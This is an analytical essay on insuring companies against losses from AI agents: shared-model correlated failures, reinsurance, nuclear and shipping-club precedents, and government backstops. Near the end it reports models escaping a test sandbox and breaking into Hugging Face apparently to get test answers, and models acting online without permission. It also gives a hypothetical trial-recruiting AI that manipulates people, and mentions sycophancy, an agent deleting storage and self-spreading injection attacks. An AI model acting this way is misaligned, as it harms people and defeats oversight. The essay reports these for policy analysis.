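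A minimum can also become the amount that everyone buys. Shavell's model predicts this, because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing from cover above it. Lawmakers may also leave the minimum unchanged for decades. California required drivers to carry only $15,000 of cover for one injured person from 1967 until 2025, by which time prices had risen about ninefold. Agents' powers can grow much faster than prices, so a fixed dollar minimum could become too low within a year or two. A minimum tied to how much money an agent can move, or how many outside systems it can change, would rise automatically when a company gave its agent more power.

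## Correlated losses from shared AI models

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so hundreds of an insurer's customers could make claims in the same week. Compulsory insurance can ensure that a company has the money to pay for its own agent's mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the insurer can pay that many claims at once. Losses that affect many policyholders at the same time from a common cause are called correlated losses, and insurers call their exposure to them accumulation risk.

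Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. CSIS quotes him as saying that they can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that leads to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The total can be the same in both cases, since 10,000 losses of $50,000 also come to $500 million. The difference is that a policy limit protects an insurer against one huge claim but doesn't stop 1,000 customers from claiming $1 million each after the same fault.

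Cyber insurers have worried about correlated losses for years. Steve Pacheco of Munich Re Specialty told Leader's Edge, a magazine for insurance brokers, that the threat of a systemic event "keeps most cyber underwriters up at night". Insurers also use this fear to justify narrower cover, so their statements aren't neutral. Trout, Kalinich and colleagues think the accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly.

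### How one cause can reach many agents

Trout and colleagues describe several ways this could happen:

- A provider releases a faulty model update. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become sycophantic. A similar update could make hundreds of refund agents too generous on the same day.
- One attack works on many agents. Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.
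- A supplier has an outage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, and a model provider can also go offline by itself.
- A shared tool or connector has a flaw. One vulnerability affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customers' records.
- Agents set each other off. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another, and companies' purchasing or pricing agents might do the same.

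A court ruling that expands liability could also raise expected claims from every policyholder, even if no agent behaves differently. So far, self-spreading attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations, and failures involving many agents haven't caused catastrophic losses.

The concern about faulty updates and outages rests largely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together holding over 80% of enterprise use. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It doesn't mean that 80% of agents would fail together, because an even split would give each provider about 27%, and each provider offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues also say that most developers keep a backup model from another provider ready, but they think model providers have yet to match the big cloud companies' uptime.

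### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $0.3 million. It would pay more than $1.9 million in fewer than one year in 200.

If there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared model fails and costs 300 of the policyholders $100,000 each, the average annual loss rises by only $0.3 million, to $1.3 million. But a year with such a failure costs about $31 million, including ordinary losses, and the standard deviation rises nearly tenfold, to $3 million.

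Under the EU capital rule described earlier, an insurer must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer with only these policies would therefore need about $31 million in reserve instead of $1.9 million. If holding that reserve costs 8% a year, it adds about $8,000 a year for each of the 300 policyholders to the $1,000 the insurer expects to pay in claims. Few companies would pay $9,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

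Insurers normally make their results more predictable by selling more policies. Xu and colleagues show why that doesn't work here. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (*S* − *I*)²

where *q* is the chance of a shared failure, *S* is the average loss per policy in a year with one, and *I* is the average in a normal year. In the example, *q* is 1%, *S* is $31,000 and *I* is $1,000. The formula gives a variance of 8.91 million, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about $2,985. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula.

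| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $315 | $3,002 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $2,987 |
| 100,000 | $31 | $2,985 |

The table assumes that 30% of the new customers also depend on the shared model. An insurer does better if its customers' agents fail for different reasons. If the 300 policyholders were split evenly between two models, each with its own 1% chance of failing, the expected cost would stay the same, but a typical failure would cost $15 million instead of $30 million.

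### Limits and exclusions for shared failures

The insurer could limit itself to 100 customers that depend on any one model, so that a model's failure would cost it at most $10 million. But it would need to know which model each customer uses, and Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks this across the market.

An insurer can also offer less cover for shared events than for ordinary ones. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes cyber policies with separate limits, deductibles and coinsurance for attacks or failures that could affect many companies. A customer might have $1 million of cover for an ordinary attack but $100,000 for a widespread one. Chubb says in *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* that customers can see the price of this cover and choose how much to buy. Chubb appears to be stricter about AI. Tom's Hardware, summarising the Financial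 Times, reports that Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes those that could be widespread.

Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026), an amendment to a cyber policy, removes almost all cover when related hacking attacks hit 150 other customers with the same insurance within 90 days. Attacks can count as related if they exploit the same vulnerability or affect the same supplier. If each customer lost $100,000, the insurer would pay $15 million for an attack that hit 150 customers, but little or nothing for one that hit 151. Customers can't know in advance whether they will be covered, because that depends on how many others are hit.

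Insurers could instead exclude losses by their cause. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, including outages, defects and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). According to Claims Journal, a Verisk executive told Reuters that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. These would be narrower than the general AI exclusions of 2026.

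Excluding all model failures could remove much of the cover customers want. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found eight products that advertise cover for hallucinations, but none that covers a shared model's failure across many policyholders. Under some policies, it is unclear whether one customer could claim for its own loss from such a failure. The full contracts may differ from the public descriptions.

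It can also be hard to tell whether the model caused a loss. At PocketOS, the model generated the command to delete the storage volume, but it could run it only because Cursor's software allowed it to and a powerful access token was available to it. Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator might rerun the prompts on the model alone, without the developer's software. That requires detailed logs, and few claims would be large enough to justify the work.

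### Counting events and buying reinsurance

Many policies contain clauses that combine related losses into one event. Suppose a flaw makes the retailer's agent wrongly refund $100 to each of 2,000 customers, and the policy has a deductible of $50,000 per event. If the refunds count as one event, $150,000 of the loss is above the deductible. If they count as 2,000 events, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

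Whether losses count as one event or many also matters between an insurer and its reinsurer. Suppose the reinsurer pays for losses above $5 million per event, and a model failure leads to 300 claims of $100,000. If this is one event, the reinsurer pays $25 million. If it is 300 events, the insurer pays the full $30 million. An insurer could therefore benefit from telling its customer that the losses were many events and telling its reinsurer that they were one.

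Billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts often consider whether losses happened close together in time and place, but that helps little when the same model fails in 40 countries. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts define how losses are linked, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

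A reinsurer that covers hurricanes and earthquakes as well as AI can absorb a $30 million model failure, because the failure is unlikely to coincide with those disasters. CSIS argues that pooling fails when one model can affect everyone, because the pool behaves like one large policyholder. This is true of a reinsurer that covers only AI policies. For a diversified reinsurer, the argument is much stronger when losses reach tens of billions of dollars, and governments may then have to help.

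### What happened after NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that didn't clearly address such attacks. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but courts in New Jersey ruled against them. Leung and colleagues recount that by 2020, Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses.

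In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Insurers coped with the outage partly because they covered so little of the loss. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours.

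Houston Casualty's exclusion could apply to an attack like NotPetya but not to an accident like CrowdStrike's, because the exclusion applies only to hacking attacks. If an insurer copied this wording into an AI policy, it would still have to pay for losses from a faulty model update.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good guide to what would happen if a model went offline, since agents would stop working until someone fixed the problem. A faulty update could be worse because the agents would keep working. The provider could restore the old model within hours, but that wouldn't recover payments the agents had sent or files they had deleted.

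### The provider's incentive to prevent failures

If a policy excludes model failures, the retailer bears the risk of failures it can't prevent. It can still limit the damage with the refund cap and separate backup described earlier, which work no matter which model fails. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of a server in Ghana that had escaped the malware because a power cut had taken it offline.

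Only the provider can make an update to the model safer. Suppose 10,000 companies depend on a model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it costs each company $100,000, or $1 billion in total. The provider could halve that chance by spending another $2 million a year on testing, which would reduce its customers' expected losses by $5 million a year. But each customer would gain only $500 a year, too little to be worth negotiating over.

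The provider's own liability may be too small to make it pay for the tests. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms. If each customer pays $20,000 a year, the provider would owe at most $200 million after the fault. The extra testing would then save it an average of $1 million a year in damages, half of what the testing costs. The provider might still run the tests for fear of losing customers.

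Insurers would together gain $5 million a year from better testing if they covered correlated losses from a shared model, but nothing if they excluded them. If they did cover these losses, a few large insurers could press the model's provider to test more thoroughly.

If an insurer sued the provider to recover what it had paid, the fee-based cap would generally limit its claim too. After the failure that hit 300 policyholders, the insurer would pay $30 million and could recover at most $6 million. Courts don't always enforce such caps. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over about $500 million in losses from the outage, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let its gross negligence claim proceed. Still, a lawsuit that a provider might lose years later puts much less pressure on it than having to pay for all the damage would.

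### Surcharges and backup models

Insurers could charge more to customers that rely on a popular model. In the example with 1,000 policies, each company exposed to the shared failure would pay a surcharge of about $9,000 a year, and a company using a model that no other customer uses would pay no surcharge. This would encourage companies to use different models, but some would move to worse ones. Suppose a less popular model has a 3% chance of an ordinary loss instead of 1%. A company would switch to it to avoid the $9,000 surcharge, even though its expected ordinary losses would rise by $2,000. Its total expected losses, including those from the shared failure, would rise from $2,000 to $3,000, although the insurer's worst year would become less severe.

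Such a surcharge also penalises a provider for being popular, however carefully it tests its updates. To reward careful providers, insurers would have to charge less for models whose providers release changes gradually or let customers stay on an old version while testing the new one.

Discounts for keeping a backup model are more promising, at least for outages. If the retailer's main model goes offline, its agent can switch to another provider's model and keep answering customers. The retailer would have to test the backup on its own refund rules first, because the same instructions can produce different behaviour in another model. If thousands of companies switched at once, they could overload the second provider. Trout and colleagues therefore want shared systems that spread demand across providers.

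A backup doesn't help if nobody notices that the main model is making mistakes. To detect mistakes, the retailer could have a second provider's model check large refunds, or stop the agent automatically when refunds exceed their normal level. A second model might catch errors caused by a bad update to the first, but an attack that works on both could get past it.

### When everyone uses the same safeguard

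CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection software, which many cyber insurers require or reward with a discount. Insurers didn't require CrowdStrike specifically, but when they all ask for the same kind of product, they can increase companies' dependence on its largest suppliers.

A shared filter that blocks dangerous actions by agents could also cause correlated losses. Suppose all 1,000 policyholders install the same filter, and it halves their ordinary losses, saving $500,000 a year. There is also a 0.1% chance each year that a faulty update to the filter costs every policyholder $100,000. That adds $100,000 a year to expected losses, so the filter is still worth having. But the insurer faces a possible loss of $100 million from one event. If the policyholders were split evenly among five filters from different suppliers, a failure of one would cost about $20 million.

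Insurers can reduce the risk of correlated losses by requiring a result instead of a specific product. For example, they could require an agent to block a certain share of test attacks and let each developer decide how. Developers would then be less likely to depend on the same filter, although they might all miss the same attacks if insurers used the same test.

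## Whether insurers would cover catastrophic harm from agents

If a faulty filter cost each of an insurer's 1,000 customers $100,000, the insurance industry could pay the $100 million. It couldn't pay for harm on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Trout and colleagues say caused more than $10 trillion of direct, health-related losses in the United States alone. Insurers might cover disasters between those sums if AI developers or governments shared the cost.

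### How large a loss insurers could pay

American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, and reinsurers worldwide hold roughly $700 billion. That money also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes, so insurers risk only a small part of it on any one danger.

Insurers have risked very little of their money on AI. The highest reported limit for an AI policy is $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, from its own funds to settle a copyright lawsuit that involved no disaster.

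Past losses give a better idea of how much insurers can pay when they have to. The figures below come from Trout, from Trout and colleagues, and from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Event | Loss | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion insured | Private insurers |
| NotPetya attack, 2017 | $3 billion insured | Private insurers |
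| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $32.5 billion insured, about $80 billion in total | Private insurers, which then cut back terrorism cover |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | More than $90 billion of damage to the public | The operator, with help from the Japanese government |
| COVID-19 in the United States | More than $10 trillion | Mostly the people and businesses harmed, and taxpayers |

The harm that agents could do falls into three rough groups:

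- Private insurers could cover losses of up to a few hundred million dollars by themselves, such as an agent that corrupts a large bank's payment records.
- Losses from there up to tens of billions of dollars, such as a long power cut across several states, would need a pool of companies, a government or both.
- No fund could pay for losses in the trillions, such as an engineered pandemic, and nobody would be left to claim for human extinction.

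Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers work together on data, standards and testing. That would raise the first boundary but leave the last group uninsurable.

### How well insurers price rare disasters

An insurer can't reward a developer for preventing a catastrophe without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Trout's best evidence that insurers can estimate this comes from nuclear power. According to Trout, the premiums charged around 1980 implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government study at the time had estimated one in 20,000. Trout says later data showed that the insurers were closer. Trout takes the insurers' figure from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues,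 1981).

Wood shows in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* how to infer a probability from a premium. In 1973, insurers charged $1,000 for each $1 million of cover in the top layer of a typical policy. About $580 of that was available to pay claims. If the insurers expected to break even, they must have judged that a loss large enough to reach that layer would happen no more than once in about 1,700 reactor-years.

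For a smaller loss, the size of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same method gives a chance of 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. That accident happened after American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years. The government study implied that an accident of that size would happen only once in 33,000 reactor-years, which would make the chance of one so early 1.5%. On the insurers' figure, the chance was about 38%. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the government's estimate and is quite compatible with the insurers'.

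But the top-layer price may not have been an estimate of risk. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, so an insurer that thought the chance of a payout was one in a million would have charged the same. Insurers also refused to sell more than $95 million of cover per plant. Their prices therefore reflect a reasonable judgment about accidents costing tens of millions of dollars, but are almost no guide to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

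The later data are weaker support than Trout suggests. In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo, Taylor (1992) examined how close reactor incidents between 1969 and 1990 had come to damaging the core. Taylor found that the danger had fallen substantially since the 1970s, but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute figures, which are the ones Trout needs. At a constant rate of 1 in 400 per reactor per year, today's 95 or so US reactors would damage a core about every four years, but no US reactor has done so since 1979. The insurers' figure could have been right for the 1970s only if plants became much safer afterwards.

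Insurers handled terrorism far worse. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the attacks, they excluded it or raised prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Banks often require borrowers to have insurance, so construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until the government stepped in.

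How well insurers handled the COVID-19 pandemic depended on the type of insurance they sold. Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers have a better record, though exclusions and low limits have protected them from the largest losses.

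Trout concludes that insurers price a rare disaster competently when they know they are covering it. This fits the cases, but it is easier to tell in hindsight what insurers knew. In 2000 they knew about terrorism and had paid for bombings, but they hadn't imagined an attack on the scale of September 11. Many people have described how AI might help someone build a biological weapon, yet an insurer with silent cover may be exposed to that risk without charging for it, as insurers were with terrorism. Trout therefore wants insurers to rehearse disaster scenarios, as the US terrorism insurance programme already requires. Such exercises cost little and could at least help an insurer find out what it has promised to pay for.

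### Why nuclear plants are easier to insure than agents

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. CSIS takes the idea seriously but points out that nuclear plants are unusual. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all in known locations, run by a few companies and supervised by one federal agency. An accident at a plant harms the area around it, whereas one faulty model could harm companies all over the world because agents run inside millions of business processes.

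In a blog post comparing the two industries, Reddy adds that reactor designs stay much the same for years and can fail only in ways that physics allows. An inspector who visits a plant in March can expect to find the same reactor in September, while a company may have replaced its agent's model twice by then. It is also easier to trace radiation to a leaking plant than an epidemic to advice that an AI system gave someone months earlier.

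The few companies that train the most advanced models are more like nuclear operators, and an insurer could afford to keep engineers at each of them. The nuclear precedent is therefore a reasonable guide to insuring model providers, but a poor guide to insuring a retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds.

### Who pays for an American nuclear accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners responsible for harm to the public but limits how much they have to pay. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the money now comes in layers:

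| Layer | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million per site | A policy from private insurers |
| Second | About $15 billion | Up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, collected from their owners after an accident |
| Surcharge | About $0.8 billion | Up to 5% more from each reactor's owner |
| Above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Whatever Congress decides |

Congress would have to approve any payment from the last layer, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. The law therefore guarantees less than the term "government backstop" suggests, though people often use it for this layer, including Trout and colleagues. The second layer could also be slow. Each reactor's owner pays no more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

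No accident has severely tested the US nuclear insurance system. The largest payout, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million, well within the first layer of coverage. Insurers paid quickly after that accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, their staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Coverage for an accident like Fukushima's, in which three reactors at one site released radiation, would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of what Fukushima cost the public.

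Private insurers provide the first layer through American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, which is a group of insurers that share one kind of risk and sell cover for it under one name. It is the only seller of this cover. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the $500 million limit. If AI developers had to pay the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for catastrophe cover, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

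More than 60 years of experience have made the cover cheap, and private insurers find it profitable. But after inflation, they haven't raised the amount they are willing to lose at one plant. The $60 million they offered in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million today, more than the current $500 million.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the plant operators, covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC began requiring this coverage after Three Mile Island because it feared an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its own site. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion in coverage.

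Trout credits insurers with a good part of the improvement in nuclear safety since the 1970s. Insurers do inspect plants, and American Nuclear Insurers' ratings of individual plants broadly agree with those of the regulator and the industry's own safety body. But the likely causes listed in Taylor's memo are new regulations after Three Mile Island, better operator training, and the industry's inspections of its own plants, with no mention of insurers. For example, one set of required changes made backup cooling-water systems 5 to 100 times more reliable. The memo comes from the regulator, so it may give regulation too much credit, but it names specific changes to equipment, which Trout doesn't do for insurers.

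### How the choice of payer changes care

Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agents cause a $100 billion disaster. Spending $10 million a year on extra testing would halve that chance, preventing $50 million a year in expected harm. The industry has four other developers of the same size.

| Who bears the loss | What testing saves the developer each year | Does it pay for testing? |
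|---|---|---|
| The developer, until it is bankrupt | $5 million | No |
| The developer up to $1 billion, then the government for free | $0.5 million | No |
| All five developers equally up to $25 billion, then the government for free | $2.5 million | Only if the others insist |
| An insurer up to $25 billion, at a premium that reflects testing, then the government for free | $12.5 million | Yes |
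| An insurer up to $25 billion and the government above that, both at premiums that reflect testing | $50 million | Yes |

A free backstop that starts at $1 billion weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because the government pays $9 billion that the developer would otherwise lose. A backstop that starts at $10 billion would not reduce its incentive to test, because bankruptcy already protects it from losses above that amount. The higher backstop might still encourage the developer to release riskier agents, because investors and customers would worry less about a disaster.

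Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. It charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear system, which they say has earned the government a modest amount overall.

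The equal split among the five developers works like the second nuclear layer, where the owner of the damaged reactor pays no more than any other owner. Splitting equally gives the careless company little reason to improve. But the other four would together save $10 million a year if it tested more, so they have good reason to press it to do so or to help pay for the testing. Reddy says nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly because one operator's negligence could cost all of them money.

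The last two rows of the table depend on someone knowing the chance of disaster. If that chance is really 1 in 100,000, testing prevents only $500,000 a year of expected harm and isn't worth $10 million. An insurer that can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance can't say which tests should earn a discount.

### Captives and catastrophe bonds

A large developer could also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this. If the captive pays a $300 million claim, the developer has still lost $300 million, so it still has a reason to avoid the loss. But nobody outside the company examines its agents, and the captive's managers work for the developer, so they can hardly refuse to cover a product that it wants to release.

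Captives often buy reinsurance, which can weaken care further because the reinsurer bears part of the loss and may be relying on the captive's own opinion of how safe its parent is. Trout also argues that a captive needs a strong financial rating less than other insurers do, because it doesn't have to attract outside customers.

Insurers can raise money for catastrophic claims from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. If an insurer sells $100 million of these bonds, investors put the full amount in a trust and receive interest well above the normal rate. If a disaster specified in the bond's terms happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Because investors pay upfront, the insurer doesn't have to worry that they won't pay after a disaster. But the cover is expensive, and catastrophe bonds supply only about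 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

Trout and colleagues doubt that, as some people hope, the price of these bonds would reveal how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Their reason is that investors know much less than developers about what the models can do. Investors also don't inspect laboratories. A bond could make a developer safer only if someone else assessed the developer first and investors charged safer developers less interest.

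### A mutual for the largest developers

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual in which the most advanced developers would insure one another against catastrophes. Members would pay the mutual according to their risk, lend it engineers who understand the technology, and fund safety research that no company wants to fund alone. No single member would control the mutual, so it would be a better check on each of them than a captive would be. Trout says the US government could encourage a mutual simply by indicating that it wouldn't oppose one, since a 1945 law already protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law.

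If the developers refused, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association. Premiums would be higher, because outside insurers would want a profit, and the insurers would probably do less to prevent losses. But the association would still have staff whose only job was to study AI catastrophes.

A mutual of AI developers would have fewer members than the nuclear system has reactors. To raise $15 billion, the amount in the second nuclear layer, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. They might also be unable to pay, because if one company's agents caused a disaster, investors could abandon the whole industry, and the other four would owe the money while their own value was collapsing. Collecting the money in advance would solve this, but it would tie up billions of dollars that developers would rather spend on computers.

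The mutual's members would also be fierce competitors, so they might use its rules to burden a smaller rival, or agree on standards that suit all of them. Trout acknowledges that an insurer with no competitors could oppose stricter safety standards for an industry, because they would make its other policyholders easier to sue.

### Pools modelled on shipping clubs

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutuals for a much wider group, including the companies that use agents. The model is the shipowners' clubs that began in Britain in 1855, when ordinary insurers wouldn't cover injuries to crew or damage to other people's property. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and can call on their members for up to about $9 billion in total. A shipowner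 that ignores a club's safety rules can lose its cover.

Afroze proposes separate insurance pools for finance, healthcare and hiring. Organisations above a certain size would have to join, for instance any that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself. All the pools would share the part of a claim between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

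Sharing claims works well for ships because a collision off Singapore doesn't cause another off Rotterdam. But a hospital, a bank and a recruiter in separate pools may all use agents built on the same model, so one fault could empty all three pools at once. The top layer of cover would also depend on reinsurers, and insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. Afroze's pools look more useful for large but separate losses, such as a hiring agent that rejects thousands of qualified people at one company. Each pool would also know its own industry, so it could check members' safeguards more closely than a general insurer would.

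### A government backstop in stages

CSIS wants Congress to design a backstop now but delay it until there is better data on AI incidents. (Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the research.) Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay above that. The law would define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who decides. Otherwise, insurers and the government could spend years in court over whether a disaster qualified.

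Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out could lead developers to take more risks, because they would expect the government to pay for a disaster. Charging developers for the backstop would reduce that problem, and Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also demand security measures and transparency in return.

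Waiting to set up a government backstop also has a downside. Governments tend to rescue important industries and help disaster victims whether or not they have promised to, so AI developers may already be relying on a free backstop. An explicit one that they had to pay for could make them more careful than they are now.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

All of these arrangements fail if the loss is large enough. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance policy. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that a company in that position has no financial reason to care whether even more people could die. He also objects to copying the Price-Anderson limit, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

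Weil would have courts punish companies for disasters they narrowly avoided. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system like that might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. The court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

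Charging developers for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, courts could charge $10 billion for each near miss, and developers as a group would face the full expected cost. If there were only ten, courts would have to charge $1 trillion each time, which no company could pay. If courts could still collect only $10 billion each time, developers would face 1% of the expected cost.

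Some kinds of near miss seem common. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The following month, a British government institute reported that models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety tests, according to CSIS. But the Hugging Face break-in caused little damage, so a court would have few injuries to base an award on. And a hundred break-ins might be little help in estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, which could happen without warning.

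Judges would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a huge one, which insurers and researchers can't yet do reliably. Developers would have a stronger reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about punitive damages, which Weil would expand, and that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure.

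### Rules set in advance

Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may have to approve advanced AI systems before release, as they do with medicines. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to set rules now instead of waiting for insurers. This has a clear advantage for harm that nobody could pay for, because a rule that forbids release until a model passes a test applies equally to a company with $2 million and one with $2 trillion, and takes effect before anyone is hurt.

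Deciding what to require is difficult. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a very advanced AI system is safe, so a company could follow every rule and still cause a catastrophe. Trout adds that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, so deciding what to require is as hard for a government agency as for an insurer. These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed list of safeguards. They apply less to requirements to report incidents or let outsiders test a model, because a regulator can demand this information, which insurers also need, before it knows which safeguards are right.

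Some people worry that insurance would make such rules less likely. If insurers appear to be managing the danger, a legislature may see no need to hire experts or pass laws. The government could then be unprepared if insurers withdrew. Trout calls this concern "very warranted", but replies that private and public rules can support each other, as they did with airbags. An industry may also police itself better when it expects the government to step in if it doesn't.

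Nuclear power supports Trout's reply in one respect, because strict federal rules and private insurance have coexisted for decades. But American Nuclear Insurers has only covered plants that the government had already licensed and continued to inspect, so its record can't show how well insurers would prevent catastrophes in an industry where developers need no licence to train or release a model.
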